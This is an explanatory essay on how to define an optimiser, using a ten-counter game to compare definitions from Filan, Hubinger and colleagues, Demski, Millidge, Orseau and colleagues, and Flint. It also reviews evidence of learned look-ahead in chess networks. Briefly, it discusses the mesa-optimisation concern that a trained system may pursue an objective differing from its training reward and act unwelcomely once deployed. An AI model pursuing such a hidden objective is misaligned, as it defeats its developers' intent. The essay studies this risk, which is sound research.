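Yudkowsky's 2026 version of *Optimization* keeps the measure in bits but begins by calling optimisation a viewpoint that is useful when an outcome is easy to predict by supposing that something steered towards it. A checkers program that only read stored moves would count as an optimiser to anyone who knew that it never lost but couldn't predict its moves. But in the next sentence Yudkowsky says that an optimisation process works by searching for actions and plans, which this program would never do.

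## Must an optimiser search internally?

Writers on optimisation disagree about whether a program that only reads stored moves can be an optimiser. Some define an optimiser by how it works inside, others by what it achieves or how an observer can best predict it. The ten-counter game helps compare these definitions because very different programs can play it identically.

The search player runs a full minimax search on every turn, the table player reads its move from a table, and the rule player divides the pile by three and takes the remainder. A fourth player, the value player, has a table that records only whether each pile size is a win or a loss for the player to move. It looks up the pile that each legal move would leave and chooses a move that leaves a losing one for the opponent. With eight counters, it can leave seven, which is a win for the opponent, or six, which is a loss, so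 it takes two.

When they move first from ten counters, all four make the same moves and always win. A definition based only on those moves therefore puts them in the same category.

### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan (2018) worried that people might run optimisers without realising it. If a controller trained to get a high reward learns to pick actions by optimising for something else that coincided with the reward during training, it might do something unwelcome once deployed. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running it.

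Filan argued against definitions on which a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. By these definitions, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, but Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that an optimiser designed.

Filan admitted that Yudkowsky's definition can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. His other example, his liver, is harder to exclude because it is too complicated to describe simply. The liver greatly increases his bank balance, since without it he would die and stop earning money, but it seems wrong to say that it optimises his bank balance.

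All four counter players pass this comparison, since they always win and a coin-tosser wins only one game in sixteen against a perfect opponent. But the test can also reject a system that is clearly optimising. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so the test rejects him even though he is trying to win.

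The same thing happens if the table player is on standby behind the search player. Their side would win without the search player, so by this test the search player contributes nothing, even though it examines all 89 sequences before its first move.

A reply to Filan suggests that he may be optimising for something slightly different, such as winning by himself. This could excuse any behaviour, so the reply adds that the goal has to be simple. It also gives a harder case, in which Alice likes paintings and has overwhelming evidence that pressing a button creates them, when it actually destroys them. If we infer her goal from her results, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

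Filan didn't have a definition, but thought a good one would refer to the algorithm inside the system. He counted gradient ascent as optimisation because each step improves the score a little. One commenter thought that optimisers exist only in the minds of observers, and that bubbles in boiling water seem less alive once we understand them. Filan replied that he could fully understand a program running UCB, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and still consider it an optimisation algorithm. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met his requirements.

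### Searching for a high score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) adopted the bottle-cap example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and proposed defining an optimiser by its internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They wanted to know when training would produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, and whether its objective would match the one used in training.

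*Risks from Learned Optimization* settles three of our four cases. It counts planning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible plans, so the search player qualifies. It says that a model that separately learns the right output for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser, which excludes the table player. It also notes that simple rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce an optimiser for that game. The rule player follows such rules, so it is not an optimiser either.

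The value player is harder to classify. It scores two possible outputs with its table and chooses the one with the higher score. Read literally, the definition makes it an optimiser. But saving the results of its comparisons in advance would turn it into the table player, which is not an optimiser, without changing how it plays.

Hubinger and colleagues may not have meant to count such a small search. They discuss DQN, in which a neural network estimates the value of each available action and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. They suggest that a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. If comparing the estimates were enough to make it one, it would qualify without the tree search. However, they are discussing the learned network, and the program compares the estimates outside that network,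 so the example doesn't show how they would classify the whole program.

A definition could exclude the value player by requiring the search to work out something the program hasn't already stored. The search player calculates which piles are lost, whereas the value player reads this from its table. But the checkers program does some of both, and a larger database would leave it less to work out, so this definition would make optimisation a matter of degree. That may be acceptable, since Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser.

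### Selection and control

Demski (2019) responded in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try an option, evaluate it and try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and each action it takes affects both the result and its later options.

*Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile has to steer towards it along a single path. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back could keep visiting places until they found it.

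Demski describes a chess program as a controller that uses selection internally. It plays each real game only once, but before each move it tries many possibilities in a model of the game. The search player does the same. The value player also does a little selection. Demski notes that a program can check every option and output the best if checking takes little enough computation, and the value player has at most two options to check.

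The table player and the rule player are controllers without selection. Demski similarly points out that a guided missile may track a target and steer by a formula without comparing possible routes. Such a missile would have no goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though it represents the target and works out how to reach it.

The rule player also works a little like a thermostat, since its replies keep bringing the pile back to a multiple of three. Demski thought it might be possible to measure control in a way that gives a high score to systems with complicated feedback, whether or not they search, and a low score to bottle caps.

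He also tried to make the distinction between selection and control precise, but two criteria he considered have counterexamples. The first is that selectors get perfect feedback about each option and controllers don't. But an ordinary chess search is a selector that can't directly measure how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The second is that only the final output of a selector matters, whereas every output of a controller does. He considers evolution to be selection, but its intermediate outputs matter because every generation has to survive.

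Demski eventually suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system. We can look inside the search player and see it comparing lines of play, or we can look at its record and see how often it wins. When a controller searches in a model, Demski compares the difference between selection and control to that between a map and its territory. A search can do no better than its model, and its success depends on the real game, so a search player with the wrong rules could search perfectly and still lose.

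### Direct and amortised optimisation

The value player is classified differently under the distinction in Millidge (2022), *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation as it arises, for example by building a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser goes straight from the situation to an answer, using a function shaped by earlier solutions. Producing those solutions takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

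In the ten-counter game, the search player repeats its search every time it plays. Someone filling in the table backwards needs to examine only 19 moves, once, and the table player can then use the finished table.

Millidge is mostly thinking of neural networks that learn from many examples and generalise to new situations. A table is an extreme case because it doesn't generalise at all. He also counts Q-learning as amortised, although it learns a value for each action and chooses by comparing them. By this standard, the value player is amortised too. It needs to know what each move leads to, but it doesn't plan any further.

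Whether a player's rule is amortised depends on where the rule came from. The sliding-puzzle formula was amortised, because the blogger fitted it to a list of correct moves. Someone who thought of leaving multiples of three may never have worked out individual solutions, so that rule may not be amortised.

Millidge calls both direct and amortised optimisers "optimisers", so he doesn't require search during play. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of his post, treats them as two ends of a spectrum. The checkers program would fall in between, since its databases are amortised and its solver is direct. Someone discussing the summary said that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The main difference is that a mesa-optimiser has to come from training, whereas a programmer can write a direct optimiser by hand.

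### Predicting a system by its goal

We can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. As *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) explains, he defined an intentional system as one that this stance predicts successfully. He didn't require the system to "really" have beliefs.

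An opponent who doesn't know the rule of three can predict any of the four players by assuming that the player wants to win. This works equally well for the table player, even though it has no representation of winning. The assumption adds nothing for an observer who knows the rule, as with Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description: a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs, and an agent, which pursues a goal. An observer who starts with even odds can use Bayes' rule:

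*P*(agent) = *M<sub>g</sub>* ÷ (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*)

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same average over the possible devices. The observer's assumptions determine how much weight each agent or device gets.

In one set of experiments, an object moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. It can be described as an agent heading for one of the balloons, or as a device that reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. The agent description suited some paths better and the device description suited others.

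We can apply their formulas to the ten-counter game. Suppose a device has a separate habit for each pile size, and an agent wants to win but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. As before, the opponent always takes one counter, so the player needs four correct moves to win.

If a device could have any habits, each of these moves has a probability of 1/2, so *M<sub>d</sub>* is 1/16. An agent with mistake rate *e* makes four correct moves with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>4</sup>. Averaging this over all rates from 0 to 1 gives an *M<sub>g</sub>* of 1/5. The probability that the player is an agent is therefore (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/16), or about 76 percent. After a second identical game, *M<sub>g</sub>* is 1/9 and *M<sub>d</sub>* is 1/81, so the probability rises to 90 percent.

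These figures are the same for all four players. Even the table player, which really does have a separate habit for each pile size, looks more like an agent the longer it plays.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose the observer gives half of the devices' total weight to one that follows the rule of three, with the same unknown mistake rate. The probability after one game then drops to about 60 percent. It never rises above two-thirds, however many games the player wins, because the goal and the rule predict the same moves.

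Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as a similar borderline case, because its mechanism ("start heating if it's too cold") and its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without tree search, is easier to describe by its goal of winning at Go, because a mechanical description would need a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

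They also considered giving shorter descriptions more weight, but this causes a problem if computing time is ignored. A short program that plans by minimax is itself a device, so describing an agent as a device never makes the description much longer. If slow devices are penalised but agents' planning time is ignored, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest reducing the weight given to agents as well.

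Later work has questioned whether behaviour can settle the matter. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats agency as an optional way of describing a system, not a property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and expresses doubt that we can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle, by whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

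*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test of a system's internal state and actions that doesn't require the system to search. A POMDP is a decision problem in which some facts may be hidden. A system passes if its internal state changes as a rational agent's beliefs would and its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. Nothing is hidden in the ten-counter game, so the only belief a player needs is the number of counters left. All four players track this number and choose optimal moves, so all four should pass.

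### Returning to the target

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points to another definition, from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which seems to handle the Go master example correctly. Flint considers a whole physical system, including the optimiser and whatever it acts on. The system is optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of targets, even after something disturbs it.

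A ball rolling into a valley counts as a weak optimiser. If someone moves it partway down, it still ends up at the bottom, but a barrier can stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together optimise more strongly. Bouncing billiard balls don't count, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. Water running downhill into a lake is presumably also a weak optimiser.

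A game with any of our four players in it also qualifies. The target is a finished game the player has won, and each opposing move is a disturbance. If someone removes a counter so that the player faces seven instead of eight, all four take one and still win. If someone adds a counter to make nine, a perfect opponent can win, but any of the four will take advantage of a mistake. A player with a weak solution might have no entry for nine. The definition therefore distinguishes players by how much of the game their solutions cover, but not by whether they search.

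However, a search can lack the robustness that Flint requires when someone disturbs the program itself. Flint's main computing example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone changes the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it. Minimax usually doesn't correct such changes, so if someone changes the value of a position halfway through, the search player may choose the wrong move.

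*Defining optimization* raises the concern that definitions like this can include some very boring systems. Anything that settles into a particular state seems to optimise for that state, although people usually use the word for something unusual or impressive. The definition also does not easily cover a program that finds a minimum in one step by solving an equation, since the program has no intermediate estimate to correct. The rule player also computes its move in one step, and qualifies only because it is part of a game that lasts several turns.

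### The four players compared

The next table applies each criterion to the ten-counter game. Verdicts marked with an asterisk are inferences from the criterion that its authors did not state. The other verdicts follow from what the authors wrote about programs of the same kind.

| Criterion | Table of moves | Table of values | Closed-form rule | Full minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: searches internally for a high score | no | yes, read literally* | no | yes |
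| Demski: selects between options | no* | yes, one move deep* | no* | yes |
| Millidge: direct or amortised | amortised* | amortised* | depends on its origin* | direct |
| Dennett: an observer can predict it by its goal | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| Orseau and colleagues: more likely an agent than a device | yes, with separate habits as the devices* | same* | same* | same* |
| Flint: its game heads for a win despite disturbances | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes* |

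Filan isn't in the table because he says what a definition should do but doesn't give one. He prefers to look at the algorithm, so the search player would probably count as an optimiser, but it's unclear whether the value player would.

### What the answer is for

One reason to care about a program's workings is that they can affect what it does in situations nobody has tested. Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave very differently from how it behaved before, while an amortised one depends on how well its learned function generalises. We can test this by changing the counter game:

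| Change | Table of moves | Table of values | Closed-form rule | Full minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 counters | no entry | takes 2, correctly | takes 2, correctly | takes 2, correctly |
| 1,000,000 counters | no entry | no entry | takes 1, correctly | correct in principle, but too slow |
| 8 counters, and whoever takes the last one loses | takes 2, wrongly | takes 2, wrongly | takes 2, wrongly | takes 1, correctly |

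With eleven counters, the value player succeeds because its moves leave ten or nine, and both are in its table. This gives it a slight advantage over the table player, but it can't handle twelve. The rule works for any pile but fails if the aim changes so that taking the last counter loses. The search player adapts, as long as someone tells it the new aim.

Search therefore makes a difference here, but it isn't always what helps a program handle new situations. The rule player does much better with very large piles because it uses a pattern that the search player doesn't use.

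Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when search should be useful. Suppose a task comes in *N* versions that need completely different strategies. A training process has *P* bits of optimisation power to spend, and spending *f*(*x*) of them produces a program that can apply *x* bits of its own while it runs. Training has to divide what remains between all the versions, but the program can use its own *x* bits on whichever version it faces. The total for each version is:

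(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

If each bit of optimisation at run time takes *c* bits to build in, this equals *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *c*/*N*). Search is then worth building in when *N* is greater than *c*, so the case for it is stronger in tasks with more variety. The paper presents this as a toy model, and it leaves out cases like the rule of three, where one short rule can cover all pile sizes because they don't need completely different strategies.

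They are more deeply concerned that a system might pursue a coherent but dangerous objective. They assume that search is a good sign of this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The table player shows that search isn't necessary, at least in a small game, because it pursues a win from every pile size in its table without searching. Search also doesn't guarantee behaviour that makes sense to an observer. If the search player had a random score for each finished game, it would examine just as many sequences, but its moves would look aimless.

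Someone who only has to play against one of these programs doesn't need to know how it works. They can usefully assume that it will win if it can, and a behavioural definition explains why that assumption is reliable. The definition doesn't explain who or what is responsible for the wins. Filan credits the bottle cap's success to its designer, and the credit for the table player's wins may likewise belong to whoever filled in the table.

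## Do trained game players with no search routine search anyway?

We can tell from their code that the table player and the rule player don't search. A trained neural network is harder to classify. It turns a position into a move through a fixed series of calculations, using millions of numbers called parameters. A training program gradually adjusted these numbers until the network's outputs matched the training examples. The code has no routine for trying out moves, but training might have produced something similar inside the network.

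These networks play strongly, not perfectly. Nobody has solved chess or Go, so nobody could even check whether a network plays them perfectly.

### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, combines a network with a search (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

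The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, it starts from the current position and follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network rates highly but it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there. After many rounds, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

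During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself using this search. The training program adjusted the network's probabilities to match the search's choices, and its estimates to match the winners of the games. In Millidge's terms, the network amortises the search. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better training examples.

Silver and colleagues trained the program for 40 days and 29 million games, then tested it with five seconds per move. They also tested the network alone, playing its most probable move. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games. By the usual Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula may not be reliable over such a large gap.

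The network was still a strong player. It finished only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 and used 176 graphics processors to search.

### Exchanging search for training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero's method. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and measured how far each network fell below it.

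Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the 9×9 board and varied their searches from one position to 512 per move. With ten times as much computation in training, a player could use about a fifteenth as much per move and stay equally strong. This held down to a search of one position, where the player relies on the network alone. At that rate, a player that examines 225 positions per move would need about a hundred times as much training to play equally well without search.

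These figures are ratios rather than amounts of computation. The largest training runs on the 9×9 board used about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so multiplying the training by ten saves computation overall only if the player then makes a very large number of moves. Jones had assumed that computation during play was much "cheaper" than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thought the key difference was that a search only has to deal with one position, while training has to cover the whole range of positions. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction in their toy model, which divides the training effort between all the versions of a task.

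Jones's best players did about as well as MoHex over 128 games. But they searched 64 positions per move, and 128 games can't cover every line of play, so the result doesn't show that a network alone can play 9×9 Hex perfectly. The computation needed for perfect play, by this measure, rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

Later work has extended part of this result to two solved games, Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in both games also rises predictably with training. The paper credits Jones's work on Hex with finding the trade-off between training and search.

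### A chess network trained on Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of a conventional chess search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

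Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of how good the move is. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. The program therefore resembles the value player in the ten-counter game, which compares a few scores but looks no further ahead.

This player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of humans and programs may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

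In one test, the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, each of which required a complete sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 percent of the 10,000 puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so the network does more than look up memorised positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Both produce move probabilities, called a policy, and an estimate of the result, called a value. A program that uses only the policy plays the most probable move, much as the table player reads off its move, while one that uses only the value has to compare the positions its moves lead to.

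| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

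Storing moves works as well as storing values and comparing them if the table is complete and correct. These networks are imperfect, and comparing values just one move ahead adds 215 Elo points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

Ruoss and colleagues' player also had trouble finishing games. They had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, however long it took, so the network gave quick and slow wins the same score. It sometimes switched between winning plans and made no progress, as can happen to a program whose table lists wins and losses but not distances. To prevent this, they had the player check with Stockfish when its five best moves all scored above 99 percent. If Stockfish also scored them that high, the player used Stockfish's choice, so it relied on another program's search to finish some of its games.

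The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela program on a computer chess list in April 2026. These ratings come from a different group of players, so they aren't directly comparable with the Lichess rating of 2895.

### Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays without an external search routine might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's policy network, which is rated above 2600 on Lichess without external search.

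The network processes a position in 15 layers. In each layer it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and parts called attention heads move information between squares. Jenner and colleagues could therefore change the information about one square in one layer and see how this affected the final choice.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

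To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered version into the original. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, the average drop in the correct first move's probability was equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 percent. The effect was much smaller for unrelated squares, even when they chose the most influential one in each puzzle.

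They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. One number controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When they set it to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a drop in the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 percent.

Finally, a simple program was trained to read the player's next move after the first from the network's internal numbers. It was right up to 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random parameters. This test shows only that the information is present, but the interventions show that the network uses it to choose the first move.

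This is good evidence of look-ahead, but not of search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely to help, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires a search through possibilities using an explicit objective, and these experiments establish neither the search nor the objective.

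### Does the network compare lines of play?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for this missing comparison. He used 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. When he disrupted the information about a later move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela were weighing the two lines against each other.

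Cruz also found information about moves up to seven ply into a line, though it was weak at that distance. The network doesn't seem to treat all lines the same way. One attention head matters more when the line ends in checkmate and another when it doesn't, and their effects depend on which moves land on the same square. Cruz couldn't tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

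Even when the network finds the right line, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the numbers in each of Leela's layers into move probabilities to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output didn't. About 46 percent of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

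Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seems to have been working. Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrode it. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to choose a quieter move. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles, but it also failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

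A very small search could have corrected most of these mistakes. In 97 percent of the puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The network could usually rank the two positions correctly, but its policy output didn't reliably reflect that ranking.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but a newer Leela network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, and gives 35.8 percent to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. A program that tried each legal move and checked for checkmate would never make this mistake.

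Lin and colleagues broke the network's calculations down into small features that respond to particular things on the board, such as an enemy knight or the squares a bishop can reach. They traced how these features combine to support each candidate move, and found that the calculations for different moves run largely in parallel. In the checkmate example, a defensive consideration involving a pawn seems to have had too much influence on the network's output.

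This looks more like many local rules of thumb than a written-out search, although the descriptions of the rules are only approximate. Lin and colleagues associate one feature with checkmate threats by the enemy queen, but only 67 percent of the cases where it responds fit that description. Sandmann and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic by combining rules of thumb instead of using a general method.

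Look-ahead and rules of thumb may overlap. A network could learn that a certain knight sacrifice, followed by a forced capture, often leads to checkmate by a rook. This rule refers to a later move, so changing the network's information about that move could change its first choice. With enough rules like this, the network might pass Jenner and colleagues' tests without having a general way to explore unfamiliar lines.

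There is strong evidence that Leela does some look-ahead, and some evidence that it compares lines. Nobody has shown that it runs a general search and consistently plays the best move it finds. The causal experiments tested only Leela. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' similar network may also look ahead, but they didn't test this.

### A short rule that is hard to learn

Networks can play Nim badly even though it has a short rule for perfect play, while they play chess well, for which nobody knows such a rule. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used AlphaZero's method to train Nim players on boards with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The players did well on small boards but became much worse as the number of piles grew, and could only handle boards with fewer than ten. Zhou and Riis had expected the method to handle 50 or more.

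Ten piles isn't many for a conventional program. It can use Bouton's rule, which needs no table, or it can look up each position in a table that records whether the player to move can win. The board has about 3.7 billion positions, so at one bit each the table would take up less than half a gigabyte.

The difficulty is that the rule depends on whether the number of ones in each binary column is odd or even. Suppose every pile has one counter. The player to move wins if the number of piles is odd. If there are ten places for a pile and we can see only nine, we know nothing about who is winning, because a pile in the tenth would reverse the answer. In chess, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead, so a network can improve by learning partial patterns, but such patterns may be worthless in Nim.

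AlphaZero's method makes this problem worse because the network and the search depend on each other. Near the end of a game, the search can examine every line and find the right move. On a large board it has to rely on the network's estimates, and Zhou and Riis found that these could be no better than guesses. The search then produces bad examples, which don't help the network improve. In another of their experiments, even a modest share of wrong answers in the training data could prevent a network from learning to tell odd from even at all.

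A network can carry out the rule. Zhou and Riis mention earlier researchers who chose a network's parameters by hand so it could tell odd from even perfectly. The problem is finding such parameters through training. Zhou and Riis found that adjusting the training settings helped little, and they suggested building some of these games' mathematics into the program or designing a different kind of network.

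We therefore can't use the length of a strategy's rule to judge how easy the strategy is to learn. A failure to learn perfect play also doesn't show that perfect play requires search, since perfect play in Nim doesn't require it.

### Strong play and perfect play

Ratings and puzzle scores are averages, but a single mistake can lose the result that perfect play would guarantee. If a player has a 99 percent chance of choosing correctly each time, independently of its other choices, it will make 40 choices without a mistake in only about two-thirds of games.

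The large gap between AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search is also weak evidence that perfect play needs search. Search helps AlphaGo Zero because its network makes mistakes. A player with a complete and correct table for Connect Four has no such mistakes, so search can't improve its guaranteed result.

A network could still be part of a perfect player. Someone could train one to play Connect Four, run it against every possible sequence of replies, and check its moves with Böck's table. Wherever it made a mistake, they could store the correct move in a list of exceptions and continue the game from there. The network and the list together would play perfectly from the start of the game without a written search routine. We would still need experiments like those on Leela to learn whether the network looks ahead.

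## If the player does not search, must something earlier have searched?

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network never looks past the next move, but it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. The checkers databases and the Connect Four table also hold the results of long computations. Perhaps every player that doesn't search relies on an earlier search. Tyler raised a similar possibility in 2008 when he objected that a known solution may still have taken optimisation to produce.

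The claim that something earlier must have searched is false if taken literally, because someone could fill in a table of moves by tossing coins and happen to get every move right. In a game as large as checkers, such luck is too unlikely to matter. The claim is much more plausible there, but it depends heavily on what counts as search.

### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, asked the broader question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One definition he suggested is that a program has an agent-like architecture if it has a goal and a model of the world, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He said the question wasn't well specified and he mostly expected the answer to be no, but he thought trying to make the answer yes might show what the terms should mean.

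A giant lookup table could copy the behaviour of any agent without containing a model or a search. Garrabrant didn't count it as a direct counterexample, because finding such a table might require something with an agent-like architecture. His longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

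He included our attention because of programs that print every possible table. In the ten-counter game, for example, a few lines of code can print all 64 ways of making the first player's six real choices. One of the 64 is perfect, but it has to be picked out before anyone can use it, and printing the list doesn't do that. Picking one table from 64 takes six yes-or-no answers, or six bits, which is also what a perfect strategy scores on Yudkowsky's measure.

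Garrabrant compared his conjecture to the claim that correlation does imply causation. People who carry umbrellas may also tend to wear boots. Neither habit causes the other, but rain explains both. Similarly, a table might behave like an agent without being one, as long as an agent appears somewhere in the explanation of its behaviour.

The conjecture could become true almost by definition if anything that carries information about the world counts as a model and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search. One commenter asked whether the *Sphex* wasp, which does the same thing every time it meets the same stimulus, belongs to a larger agent that did its searching over generations of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant wanted his definition to cover evolution, but he suspected that evolution couldn't get much further than the wasp without producing an optimiser inside the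 animal.

### Attempts at a theorem

John Wentworth's research programme, *Selection Theorems*, studies the kinds of agent that processes like evolution and training produce, and lists Garrabrant's question among its aims. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes the theorem he wanted, which would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states should very probably contain a world model and a search process. This is stronger than Garrabrant's conjecture because it requires the search to be inside the system.

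Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that accepts a fairly broad range of problems or goals and returns plans that solve them. The rest of the system interacts with it only by giving it problems and receiving plans. He calls listing actions and checking their consequences "brute-force search", and his definition doesn't require it. A minimax routine that accepts the rules of any small game would qualify. The search player might not qualify if its code handles only the ten-counter game, even though it examines every line of play.

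Wentworth also gives no credit for a proof that shows only that a system behaves as if it had this structure. Such a proof would apply to both the search player and the table player.

In early 2024, Alex Altair led a team of six people who tried to state the problem mathematically. They imagined running every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions, in every environment in some collection. They would then keep only the policies that performed well and had short descriptions:

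POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = {π : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n*}

Here π is a policy, perf(π, *t*) is its overall performance after *t* steps, and len(π) is the length of its description. The length limit *n* excludes giant tables, which need a row for every possible sequence of observations, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. But *n* must be large enough to allow a real agent, or no policy that performs well may remain.

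The team hoped to show that every remaining policy has an agent structure of at least 1 − ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the policies ran for longer and came closer to perfect performance. They didn't reach a precise conjecture, because they hadn't defined agent structure or most of the other terms.

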